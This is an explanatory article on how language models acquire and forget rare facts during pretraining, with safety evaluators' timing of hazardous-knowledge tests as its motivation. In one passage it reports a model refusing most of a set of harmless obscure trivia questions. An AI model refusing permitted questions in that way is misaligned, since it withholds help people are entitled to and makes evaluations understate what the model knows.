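# When Language Models Acquire Rare and Hazardous Knowledge During Pretraining

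## What does it mean for a language model to acquire a rare fact?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Most of what it can state about the world comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next small piece of text in a vast collection of web pages, papers, books and code. Some facts appear in hundreds of thousands of these documents and others in two or three, and models recall the common facts far more reliably.

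Some technical knowledge could help a person cause mass harm. If the facts behind it are rare, a model might learn them late in pretraining, after it has learned to reason in general. The timing matters to people who test models for danger. If a model learned hazardous facts only in the last tenth of training, a test at the halfway point would find none, and that result would be little evidence that the finished model lacked them. If the facts always followed some measurable gain in reasoning, testers could treat that gain as a warning. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, found that simple skills appear in much the same order in different models. They similarly suggest that developers could use this order to check whether a model is ahead of or behind schedule, but none of their tasks, which include forming plurals and naming capital cities, concerns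 anything dangerous.

### How pretraining works

A model handles text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Its parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how much probability it gives to each possible next token. Training starts from parameters that predict nothing useful and improves them in small steps. At each step the model receives a batch, a large bundle of text sequences, and assigns a probability to every token in it, given the tokens before. The loss measures how poor those predictions were. For a batch of N tokens it is

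$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

so a token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the sum, and a token to which it gave one in a hundred adds about 4.6. An algorithm then nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the nudge. One batch and one nudge make a training step, and a checkpoint is a copy of the parameters that the developers save partway through, so that someone can test the model later as it stood at that moment.

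*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives real values for all of these from the Allen Institute for AI's model with 7 billion parameters. The institute pretrained the model on 5.93 trillion tokens in batches of about 4.2 million tokens, or roughly 1.4 million steps. The learning rate rose from zero to a peak of 0.0003 over the first 2,000 steps, then fell to a tenth of that by the end. Afterwards, the model trained on another 100 billion tokens of text chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, while the learning rate fell to zero. Researchers often call a stage like this an annealing phase.

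The institute also released every intermediate checkpoint, which is unusual. Developers of the leading commercial models do not release their training data, so research on when models learn facts relies heavily on open model families like this one.

An exposure is one occasion on which the model trains on text that states a given fact. In the Olmo 3 run, a 200-token passage would make up about one part in 21,000 of its batch, so nearly all the text contributing to the same parameter update would be about other things.

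### Common facts and rare ones

The number of documents that state a fact (its document frequency) varies enormously, following a regular pattern that statisticians call Zipfian. In an imaginary collection containing a million different facts, the most common fact appears in a million documents, the second most common in half a million, the third in a third of a million, and so on, so that the thousandth appears in a thousand documents and the last in just one. The top thousand facts account for 52 percent of all statements of fact, and the 900,000 or so facts that appear in ten documents or fewer account for 16 percent.

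Real text has roughly this shape. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that mentions of entities such as countries follow a heavy-tailed Zipfian distribution in the pretraining text of an earlier Olmo model. *LMEnt* (2025), which presents tools for tracing knowledge back to training text, reports that 99.7 percent of all entities in Wikipedia fall outside the most frequently mentioned group.

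If the imaginary facts were spread over a training run as long as Olmo 3's, with each document used once, the most common fact would appear about once every 1.5 steps. A fact with ten documents would appear once every 140,000 steps on average. A fact with a single document would appear only once, at a step determined by how the developers shuffled the data, and half of all such facts would appear in the second half of the run. Some rare facts therefore appear late for reasons unrelated to their difficulty.

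Long-tail knowledge is the usual name for the many facts that each appear in only a few documents. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) found no agreed definition. They treat low frequency as necessary but not sufficient, and divide long-tail knowledge by language, culture, specialised domain and time period. The specialised domains include both isolated facts and working methods that practitioners seldom write down, and a model may acquire the two quite differently.

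### Facts, skills and procedures

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) uses "fact" to mean a proposition that links two entities, a subject and an object, such as a band and the club where it first played. A model can rarely infer such a fact. It usually has to recall it, which it can do only if the fact appeared somewhere in its training data.

A skill is something a model can apply to cases it has not seen. One of Liu and colleagues' tasks was to turn a verb into its "-ing" form, and a model that has learned the rule can apply it to a verb it has rarely seen. Almost any page of English contains examples of the rule, so no single document matters much. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) similarly note that researchers can trace a fact to particular training documents, while a model's reasoning appears to draw on many scattered examples.

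A model that answers questions about common facts well may still get rare ones wrong. Badhe and colleagues point to models that do well on standardised bar exam questions but give made-up answers about local statutes or lower courts' procedural rules. They also cite a medical study in which openly available models missed about 60 percent of rare diseases even when the prompt described the patient's signs and symptoms.

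A procedure is an ordered set of facts, and combining them often takes some skill. A harmless example is repairing an old lacquer bowl, which requires knowing which resin to use, how thin to make each coat, how humid to keep the cupboard, and how many days to wait between coats. If a model gets each of ten such steps right 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will produce the whole procedure correctly about 35 percent of the time. At 50 percent per step, that falls to about 0.1 percent. Independence is unrealistic, since a model with some general understanding of lacquer could infer a missing step from the steps around it, and a model with a wrong idea of the craft could get most of the steps wrong together. Even so, a model can answer questions about the individual facts well before it can write out a procedure that works, so a test made up only of such questions will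 tend to date the model's acquisition of the procedure too early.

### Three tests of a fact

To say that a model has acquired a fact, somebody has to choose a test. There are three common ones.

The most sensitive method is to measure the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, using invented facts, including some about a government of Mars. They inserted the passages into the continued pretraining of an Olmo model and measured the log probability of a short target phrase after every step. It rose immediately after each exposure. They argue that these small rises add up until the phrase is likely enough for the model to produce it.

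In a completion test, the model produces the answer itself by finishing a sentence or replying to an open question. In a choice test, the model picks the answer from several options or judges whether a single proposed answer is correct.

An example with made-up numbers shows how the three can give different results. The model has to complete the sentence "The lighthouse at Norrby was designed by" with the right name, which is obscure. The multiple-choice version lists that name with three other obscure names. The table gives the probability of each name at four checkpoints.

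| Checkpoint | Right name | Likeliest wrong option | A famous engineer, not among the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 12% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.3% | 12% |
| 4 | 20% | 0.3% | 12% |

By checkpoint 2, the probability of the right name has risen twentyfold, but the model would still fail any question about the lighthouse. At checkpoint 3, it picks the right option in the multiple-choice question. It would not write the right name as its most likely answer until checkpoint 4. If the testers had included the famous engineer among the options, the model would have failed the multiple-choice question until checkpoint 4 too, so the choice of wrong answers alone can change when the model appears to acquire the fact. At checkpoint 3, a person who asked the open-ended question a hundred times would see the right name about once, with nothing to indicate that it was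 correct.

Davidson and colleagues found the same order in experiments. They trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them after each pass through the data. The models could judge whether a proposed answer was correct before they could supply one, and in one small model the ability to supply answers never caught up. The training loss fell smoothly throughout and didn't show when the gap between the two abilities opened or closed. The researchers added the facts to finished models by fine-tuning (further training on a small set of text), so the result applies to pretraining only by analogy. However, a check on real facts gave a similar result. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When shown a score, it accepted the correct one 80 percent of the time and rejected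 a false one 88 percent of the time.

Completion tests also differ in how strict they are. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if a model usually gives it when the prompt supplies the original Wikipedia passage up to the missing words. They count it as known only if the model usually answers four separate questions without the passage, two of which give the object and ask for the subject. Google's Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5 percent of facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages, against 99.5 percent from the most-viewed fifth. The gap was wider for recall. Without step-by-step reasoning, the model could recall 63.3 percent of the rare facts it had encoded, against 84.6 percent of the popular ones. Facts with a Wikipedia page are not very rare by the standards of web text, so models may well score lower on both tests for rarer facts.

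The tests can also give conflicting results after pretraining. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning cut a model's score on open trivia questions from 63.1 to 43.8 but barely changed its multiple-choice accuracy on the same facts. A tester who used only open questions would have concluded that the model had lost a lot of knowledge.

Some work from 2024 suggested that models are better at generating answers than at understanding them. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark on how well models represent the past, noted the tension between that work and its own finding that reasoning models could reject their own wrong answers when these were presented as options. For plain facts, the evidence on balance still suggests that models can recognise a fact before they can produce it. This matters here because the standard measure of hazardous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark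 (WMDP), is multiple-choice. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) criticises this format because it never tests whether a model can produce anything beyond the options given.

Dating when a model acquires a fact requires a passing score as well as a test. Liu and colleagues define acquisition as the first checkpoint at which accuracy exceeds a threshold. With a fixed threshold, such as 80 percent, ten models acquired tasks in a very similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. When the threshold was instead a fraction of each model's own best score, much of the agreement disappeared. A weak model can reach most of its best score very early and still be unable to do the task.

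### Three senses of "late"

A fact can be late in the run, meaning that a model acquires it towards the end of its own pretraining. If hazardous facts are late in this sense, testers have to examine the final model rather than an early checkpoint. Because runs differ in length, the same number of tokens can be late in one run and early in another. The checkpoint that Chang and colleagues call late had seen 1.5 trillion tokens, which would be a quarter of the way through the Olmo 3 run.

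Larger models can acquire facts that smaller ones do not. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* reports that models with 163 million parameters do not reliably learn long-tail facts from natural text. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, Calderon and colleagues found that the share of facts neither encoded nor known fell from 85 percent at 1 billion parameters to 23 percent at 27 billion. Developers who first test a training recipe on a small model would therefore be falsely reassured that a larger model won't learn such facts.

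A fact can also be late in order, meaning that the model learns it after gaining some other ability, such as general reasoning. In that case, the earlier ability could serve as a warning sign of the later one.

A fact can be late in one sense and not in another. If a model learns to reason in the first twentieth of its training run and picks up a rare fact by the end of the first tenth, the fact comes late in the order of learning but early in the run. If a small model never learns the fact, the fact may be late in size, meaning that only larger models learn it, but it can't be placed early or late in the small model's run. A study's method can obscure this second case. Liu and colleagues followed each model for up to a trillion tokens and placed every task it had not mastered by then just after the end. This is reasonable for ranking tasks, but it makes tasks the model never mastered look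 like tasks it mastered last.

Chang and colleagues measured how much one exposure to a new fact raised the probability that a model assigned to it. The increase was no larger after 1.5 trillion tokens of training than after 170 billion, but it was clearly larger in a model with 7 billion parameters than in one with 1 billion. The earliest checkpoint of the smaller model behaved erratically, so some minimum of training may be necessary. The larger model, however, learned a new fact about as well near the start of training as it did much later. If a rare fact surfaced late in such a run, the delay would therefore more likely come from the long wait for enough exposures.

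## How does recall of a fact depend on how often it appears in the training data?

A trained model recalls a fact more reliably when more of its training documents state it. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to measure this in the training text itself. Other researchers at the time used the popularity of Wikipedia pages as a stand-in for how often a fact appears.

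### Counting the documents behind a question

They started from two standard collections of quiz-like questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They found the relevant training documents with an entity linker, a program that recognises mentions of people, places and things and matches each to an entry in a reference database. Running it over 2.1 terabytes of training text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For each question, they picked one entity from the question and one from the answer, then counted the documents that mention both. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

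The largest model they tested was BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. It answered 25 percent of TriviaQA questions correctly when about ten documents were relevant and more than 55 percent when ten thousand were, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, it was also over four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter version. A second family of models, trained on different text, showed the same pattern.

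Facts that are rare in one collection of web text tend to be rare in others. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the TriviaQA questions by document count in each of five training collections, and the rankings had correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

### Is frequency the cause?

Models seem to struggle with questions about rare facts because they can't recall the facts, not because the questions are harder to understand. Kandpal and colleagues tested how well people answered questions from Natural Questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data, and so did models once the researchers put the right paragraph in the prompt.

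They also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice. The first run used a large web collection called C4. For the second, they sampled 100 questions from each band of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30 percent of the collection. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models hardly differed on questions that originally had few, because the first model already answered most of those wrongly.

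This is good evidence that documents cause recall of common facts but weak evidence about rare ones, since removing documents can't reduce recall of facts the model never learned. The experiment also compared training on all of a fact's documents with training on none of them, so it doesn't show the effect of going from five documents to ten. Better causal evidence for rare facts comes from the work by Chang and colleagues described earlier, in which each inserted passage raised the probability of an invented fact.

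### The quadrillion-parameter estimate

Kandpal and colleagues estimated how large a model would have to be to answer rare questions well. They took the Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted BLOOM's accuracy against the logarithm of model size. A straight line accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.98). When they extended the line, it reached human accuracy at more than 10^18 parameters. Their introduction gives 10^15 as an example, and they note that the figure changed with the models and questions used.

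Nobody has built a model of that size, yet recent models hold many rare facts. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the Wikipedia facts in their benchmark, though the models still recalled the rare ones less well. Their questions were different from Kandpal and colleagues', so the results don't directly test the extrapolation. They do suggest that Kandpal and colleagues' general warning about rare facts has held up better than their estimate of the model size needed.

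The extrapolation also assumed that only model size would change. All the BLOOM models trained on the same text. The largest models of that time trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, compared with nearly six trillion for Olmo 3. Kandpal and colleagues expected little from extra data, reasoning that a fivefold increase moves a fact only a short way along the curve. On the TriviaQA figures above, that increase would raise accuracy by about seven percentage points.

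### A formula for size and topic frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined size and frequency in one formula in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. A reference makes a convenient test because it has a title, authors, a year, a place of publication and usually an identifier, all of which a program can look up. The researchers raised a reference's score for correct details and lowered it for contradicted ones, then multiplied the result by a score for relevance to the topic to get a quality between 0 and 1.

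Four people checked the program's verdicts on 288 references. The program never accepted an invented reference, but it failed to confirm 17 real ones. Smith co-founded the company that makes the program, so the other authors calculated its accuracy without his ratings.

The researchers fitted the formula to 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

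P is the number of parameters, which must be in billions for the formula to match the reported scores. S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly publications. It is a proxy for how much of the training text concerned the topic. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The fitted values were α = 1.48 for the effect of size, β = 0.46 for the effect of frequency, and γ = −5.19 for the baseline.

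One of the rare topics was school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32 works in the index. Climate change had 1,222,665. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the calculation for the rare topic is

$$1.48 \times 1.845 + 0.46 \times 1.505 - 5.19 = -1.77, \qquad \sigma(-1.77) = 0.15$$

and for climate change it is

$$1.48 \times 1.845 + 0.46 \times 6.087 - 5.19 = 0.34, \qquad \sigma(0.34) = 0.58$$

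The same calculation for other sizes gives these predicted qualities:

| Parameters | School dropout prevention in rural areas | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| 405 billion | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| 1.6 trillion | 0.56 | 0.91 |

A model would need about 41 billion parameters to reach a quality of 0.5 on climate change and about 1.1 trillion to reach it on the rare topic. Smith and colleagues also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and was not among the 16 models, so its scores provide a rough check on the last row. It scored 0.90 on climate change, very close to the prediction, but only 0.43 on the rare topic. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and such models tended to fall below the curve.

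Model size accounted for 42 percent of the variation in quality and frequency for another 18 percent, which leaves 40 percent to other factors, such as the choice of training text. For example, the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 had average qualities of 0.32 and 0.05. The researchers acknowledge that their error margins are too narrow, because they treated 384 scores from only 16 models as independent.

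The S-shape suggests one reason Kandpal and colleagues' straight-line estimate could be too high. According to the formula, quality on the rare topic is 0.01 at 1 billion parameters, 0.05 at 10 billion and 0.18 at 100 billion. A straight line through those three points would not reach 0.90 until nearly 10^20 parameters. The curve itself reaches 0.90 at about 33 trillion parameters with the rounded coefficients, or about 50 trillion according to Smith and colleagues. A straight line can therefore greatly overestimate the model size needed when every model used to draw it is still near the bottom of the curve. This doesn't prove that the old estimate was too high, because BLOOM's scores followed a straight line more closely than these three points do.

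Taken literally, the coefficients imply that ten times as many parameters would improve recall as much as about 1,600 times as many works on the topic. β probably understates how much it helps to repeat one fact, because S counts works on a topic, and a new work mostly adds facts of its own and only sometimes repeats old ones. Kandpal and colleagues instead counted documents for a single fact.

Citation counts are a closer measure of how often text repeats a particular reference. The median paper recalled correctly by the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter model. Across ten models, the papers that larger models recalled generally had fewer citations.

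Recall failures were also sometimes partial. Mid-sized models often named a real paper but gave the wrong year or journal. The smallest Llama model produced nine references on political science, eight of which were the same 1971 book with different dates. Smith and colleagues studied only English-language scholarly references and did not test whether the formula holds for other facts or for procedures.

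### How far down the tail current models reach

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated the undisclosed sizes of models by testing them on obscure facts, such as the year a small museum opened. Storing such facts takes up parameters, so a model's score should reflect its size.

Li wrote or collected 1,400 questions and sorted them into seven tiers using six reference models, ranging from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if the third model answers it and the second does not. Tier 7 contains the questions that none of the six could answer. Li dropped questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. Tier 1 includes a question about the capital of Norway, tier 5 one about the year Eliot, Maine, was founded, and tier 7 one about which country Tadekho Hill is in.

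Li first had GPT-5 write candidate questions, but about 82 percent of them were in the two easiest tiers, even when the prompt asked for harder ones. Li therefore took most of the harder questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from records of computer scientists and their papers.

Across 93 open models, the average score rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, with an R² of 0.91. Some of that regularity comes from the design. Li defined the tiers using models of increasing size, so larger models tend to pass more of them in order. The scores in the hardest tiers are more informative. In tier 6, GPT-5 answered 44 percent of the questions and the newer GPT-5.5 answered 67 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 16.5 percent when it replied directly and 46 percent when it reasoned first. In tier 7, a typical model answered about 8 percent and the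 best models answered 22 to 28 percent. Li attributes part of the tier 7 score to lucky or partly informed guesses and thinks nine of the tier's questions were too easy for it.

The current version of Li's work is a revision. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis behind the first version and found two serious faults, which they described in a LessWrong forum post, *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. The original scoring deducted points for wrong answers. Li wrote that a tier's score could fall below zero, but the code stopped it at zero, which inflated the scores of small models because they guess more. About 9 percent of the questions were also faulty, often because several researchers or places shared a name. Correcting both faults cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, though Sturb and LawrenceC did not consider their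 own figure reliable either.

Li accepted the criticism and replied that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revision removes the penalty for wrong answers and 89 of the questions. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a likely range of 1.5 to 15 trillion, which is very rough. The scores are more useful here because they show that the leading models recall many facts that a trillion-parameter model missed.

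In every check that Sturb and LawrenceC made, newer open models did no better on these questions than older ones of the same size. In the revised data, which cover models released from September 2023 to June 2026, scores at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Scores on reasoning benchmarks rose quickly over the same period. If this lack of improvement at equal size holds for rare facts in general, recent models recall more of them mainly because they are larger.

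A low score can also reflect a refusal to answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85 percent of the tier 5 questions and scored 21.5 points lower overall than the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused 15 percent of them. Li suspects that Sonnet 4 knew many of the answers, though the test can't confirm this, and treats cautious models' scores as lower bounds on what they know.

Li defined the tiers by which models answered, not by document counts, so they don't directly measure rarity. Li's examples for tier 3 include the year of the Battle of Hastings, one of the best-known dates in English history. Researchers still have to count documents to learn how many a model needs to recall a fact.

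### What document counts miss

A document can mention two names without stating the fact that connects them. Kandpal and colleagues drew 300 questions from TriviaQA and read one supposedly relevant document for each. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, another 27 percent contained something useful, and 40 percent were irrelevant. If those proportions hold for rare facts, a fact counted as appearing in ten documents is stated in only about three of them.

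Counts can also be too low, because a search for a football club's full name misses pages that call it "the team" or use a nickname. Adding nicknames to the search brings in pages about other things. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* sums the counts for all variants of a name, such as "U.S.A." and "the U.S.". *LMEnt* also tags indirect mentions. More than 97 percent of the passages its searches returned were correct, compared with as few as 27 percent for searches by text string. Random errors in both directions blur the relationship between frequency and recall, so the true curve is probably steeper than the measured one.

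A model may also answer correctly without having learned the fact from any document. In the pretraining text of an Olmo model, larger countries tend to be mentioned more often, with a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithms of area and mentions. A model asked which of two countries is larger could therefore do fairly well by choosing the one that appears more often in its training text. Kandpal and colleagues could not have detected answers that a model inferred from related facts, because they discarded every question with a count of zero as a probable linking error.

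Counting the documents that mention one entity, rather than both, takes less computation but is far less informative. Over all questions, accuracy correlates with the number of documents that mention the question's entity and with the number that mention the answer's. But Kandpal and colleagues found that both correlations vanished among questions whose two entities appear together in fewer than five documents. The single-entity counts correlated with accuracy overall only because famous entities appear alongside other entities more often.

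Page popularity has the same weakness, since it describes only the subject of a fact and not the answer. It can still be a fair guide across a wide range of subjects. For 78 of Li's questions, views of the subject's English Wikipedia page correlated at 0.77 with the share of models that answered correctly. Frequency in Wikidata is a worse substitute. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.29 between how often entities appear in Wikidata and how often they appear in Dolma, a large open training collection. A researcher who used Wikidata to choose "rare" entities would therefore include many that are common in the training text.

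Li's results show that a subject's prominence is a poor guide to whether a model will recall a particular fact about it. Models got 30 percent of names and 26 percent of founding years right for obscure subjects, but 73 percent of names and only 47 percent of years for prominent ones. A famous bridge's name appears on every page about it, but its opening year appears on very few. Models did better on journals' founding years than the journals' prominence would suggest, and worse on towns'. Li attributes this to how often text about each gives dates. By the same reasoning, a model could know a well-documented field in general but lack a detail that few pages give.

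Even an exact count of the documents containing a fact would not explain why a model failed to give it. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that many wrong answers about rare facts come from failing to retrieve facts the model has stored. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved greatly when it reasoned before answering, which fits that explanation. A curve of accuracy against document count therefore combines the effect of frequency on whether the model stores a fact with its effect on whether the model can retrieve it.

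### What finished models leave open

Nearly all of these results come from tests of finished models, so they show which facts a model can recall at the end of training but not when it learned them. BLOOM, for example, answered a quarter of the questions that had about ten relevant documents. It might have learned only a quarter of those facts and kept them all, or it might equally have learned most of them and lost the majority before training ended. In the second case, the facts it still recalled could be mainly those whose documents came late in training. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need to test models repeatedly during training and count the relevant documents seen up to each test. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* uses this kind of count, with a running total for each entity up to every saved checkpoint.

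## What happens to a fact between one exposure and the next?

Whether a model retains a rare fact until the end of training depends on how much it gains from each exposure and how much of that gain it loses before the next. Chang and colleagues measured both in their experiment with invented facts.

### The experiment

GPT-4 wrote 120 encyclopaedia-style passages about fictional people, governments and other things, so the models could learn about them only from the experiment. For each passage, the researchers prepared 15 sentences with the endings missing and measured the log probability that the models assigned to the right ending. Five sentences came word for word from the passage, five were rewordings of those, and five required the model to combine information from several parts of the passage.

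The researchers then resumed the training of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They kept the original batch size of 2,048 sequences, or about 4.2 million tokens, and added 120 passages to text from the models' own training data. Forty passages appeared ten times in identical form, 100 steps apart. Another forty appeared ten times, but in a new wording each time. The last forty appeared once. After 1,000 steps, training continued for another 1,500 steps without the passages.

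### Measuring gain and retention

An exposure doesn't have its full effect at once. The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, has momentum, which means that each adjustment also carries over part of the previous ones. Chang and colleagues therefore looked for the highest log probability in the 50 steps after an exposure. If ℓ(t) is the log probability of the right ending just before step t, the immediate gain from exposure number i, which they call effectivity, is

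$$\text{gain}_i = \ell(t_i^{\text{peak}}) - \ell(t_i)$$

where t_i is the step that contains the exposure and t_i^peak is the step at which the log probability peaks.

Retention, which they call retainability, is the share of the total gain that remains t steps after the last peak. For a passage with N exposures it is

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell(t_N^{\text{peak}} + t) - \ell(t_1)}{\ell(t_N^{\text{peak}}) - \ell(t_1)}$$

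Retention is 1 at the last peak and 0 when the log probability is back where it was before the first exposure.

Suppose an ending has a log probability of −9 before the first exposure, −5 at the last peak and −6 some time later. The log probability rose by 4 and is still 3 above its starting value, so retention is 3 divided by 4, or 75 percent. This measures retention on a logarithmic scale. The corresponding probabilities are 0.01 percent, 0.67 percent and 0.25 percent, so the model's chance of writing the right ending has fallen by almost two thirds from the peak.

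### What one exposure adds

The first exposure to a passage raised the log probability of the correct endings the most, and each later exposure raised it by roughly the same smaller amount. The rise was largest for the exact sentences, smaller for reworded ones, and smallest for sentences that required combining information. When the passages appeared in ten different wordings, the gap between exact and reworded sentences almost disappeared.

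The model's gain peaked higher after ten identical copies than after ten rewordings, even on the reworded test sentences. But the model also lost more of the gain from identical copies, and by step 2,000 the two groups were at about the same level.

The larger model gained more per exposure, as noted earlier, and this held even when both models trained at the same learning rate. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) also found that larger models gained more from repeated text. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, they trained models from scratch on 7 billion tokens and inserted standard benchmark questions with their answers at random points. Inserting a question four times raised accuracy on such questions by 5 percentage points in a model with 124 million parameters and by 20 points in one with 1.6 billion.

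### How the gain fades

The gain fades quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Chang and colleagues found that retention fell in nearly a straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of the time since the last peak. The line fitted the exact and reworded sentences well (R² above 0.80) and the combined ones less well (above 0.65). They call this a power law, although the relationship they fitted is logarithmic:

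$$R(t) \approx a \log_{10}(\tau / t)$$

Here τ is the forgetting time, when retention reaches zero, and a is the share of the gain that the model loses each time t grows tenfold. (The paper's estimates of a and τ are consistent with each other only if the logarithm is base 10.) For exact sentences in the larger model, a was between 0.18 and 0.26. If a is 0.2, the model loses a fifth of its gain between steps 10 and 100, and the same amount between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

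The table gives their estimated forgetting times for exact sentences, converted to billions of tokens. It leaves out the earliest checkpoint of the smaller model, which was too erratic to fit well.

| Model | Tokens seen before the experiment | Identical copies | Different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 177 billion | 102 | 219 |
| 7 billion parameters | 500 billion | 105 | 234 |
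| 7 billion parameters | 1.5 trillion | 389 | 1,148 |
| 1 billion parameters | 494 billion | 40 | 13 |
| 1 billion parameters | 1.5 trillion | 60 | 54 |

The larger model had a longer forgetting time than the smaller one in all twelve comparisons at the two later checkpoints, across all three kinds of test sentence. Its forgetting time was about 2 to 37 times as long, with a median ratio of about 5. Part of the difference may come from the learning rate, which was higher in the smaller model's runs.

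Chang and colleagues conclude that varied wording slows forgetting, which would help explain why developers get better models when they remove duplicate documents. The table supports their conclusion about forgetting for the larger model but not for the smaller one, which forgot the reworded passages sooner.

The larger model took longest to forget at the last checkpoint because the learning rate had by then fallen from 0.00028 to 0.0001. A lower rate means smaller updates, which disrupt less of what the model has already learned. When the researchers trained all three checkpoints at the same constant rate, the last one no longer forgot more slowly.

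When the 7-billion-parameter model was trained with batches of 128 sequences, a sixteenth of the usual size, its forgetting times fell sharply, to between 1.7 billion and 8.7 billion tokens. Much of the drop occurred because smaller batches mean more updates to the model for the same amount of text. The model did gain more from each exposure, presumably because the passage made up more of its batch. The large batches that developers use in pretraining therefore probably help models keep rare facts for longer.

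### Do the estimates hold up over longer runs?

These forgetting times are all extrapolations. Chang and colleagues tracked the fading gain for about 1,500 steps, but their shortest estimate for the larger model at the normal batch size is about 17,000 steps.

Bordt and colleagues ran a longer test, inserting benchmark questions four times into the training of the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. This raised its accuracy on them by 17 percentage points, but after another 25,000 steps of ordinary training, the model had lost 87 percent of that gain. Their figures imply that they started from a checkpoint at about 1.65 trillion tokens, close to Chang and colleagues' last one. For identical copies at that last checkpoint, the formula above predicts a loss of 89 percent after 25,000 steps. The close agreement must be partly luck, since accuracy on benchmark questions is a different measure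 from the log probability of a phrase, but it suggests that the forgetting times are about right. The 1-billion-parameter model followed almost the same curve about six times faster.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on 210 billion tokens and inserted whole batches of extra text at chosen steps. The model's loss on an inserted batch was lowest about 25 steps after the exposure, which matches the delayed peak that Chang and colleagues reported. The loss then rose back to that of a similar model that had never seen the batch.

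Heavy repetition may have a lasting effect, though it did not in Bordt and colleagues' smallest model. There, even 144 copies of a question, all inserted early in training, eventually gave no advantage over questions the model had never seen. When Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the test in their larger model, they could still detect a small effect of the 144 copies at the end of training.

Some of the fading comes from weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and so gradually reduces the effect of earlier updates. But Bordt and colleagues found that models forget faster than weight decay alone would explain, and that training on new text also contributes. Frequent material may also crowd out rare material. Using the settings of published training runs, Bordt and colleagues estimate that by the end of training, models such as Llama 3 405B had forgotten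 the data from the start. Such models may still retain common facts from that early data, since those facts recur in later documents.

A test of the finished model alone can miss this forgetting entirely. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes an OLMo 2 training run in which researchers inserted documents once each and later checked whether the model still showed signs of having seen them. When they tested checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps, they found that most of each document's effect had faded. Yet in the finished model, documents from early in the run left as clear a trace as documents from much later, even though some 45 billion tokens of other text had followed the early ones. The later documents' effects had less time to fade, but they were smaller to begin with because the model saw those documents at a lower learning rate. These two differences happened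 to cancel out, and they would not have under a different learning-rate schedule.

### Does a more mature model learn facts faster?

Chang and colleagues found that the same passage did not produce a larger gain at a later checkpoint, even for sentences that required combining information. The falling learning rate could have hidden an improvement, so they repeated the comparison at a constant rate, with smaller batches, and again found none. These results count against the explanation that late learning occurs because a model needs general competence before it can make much use of a rare document.

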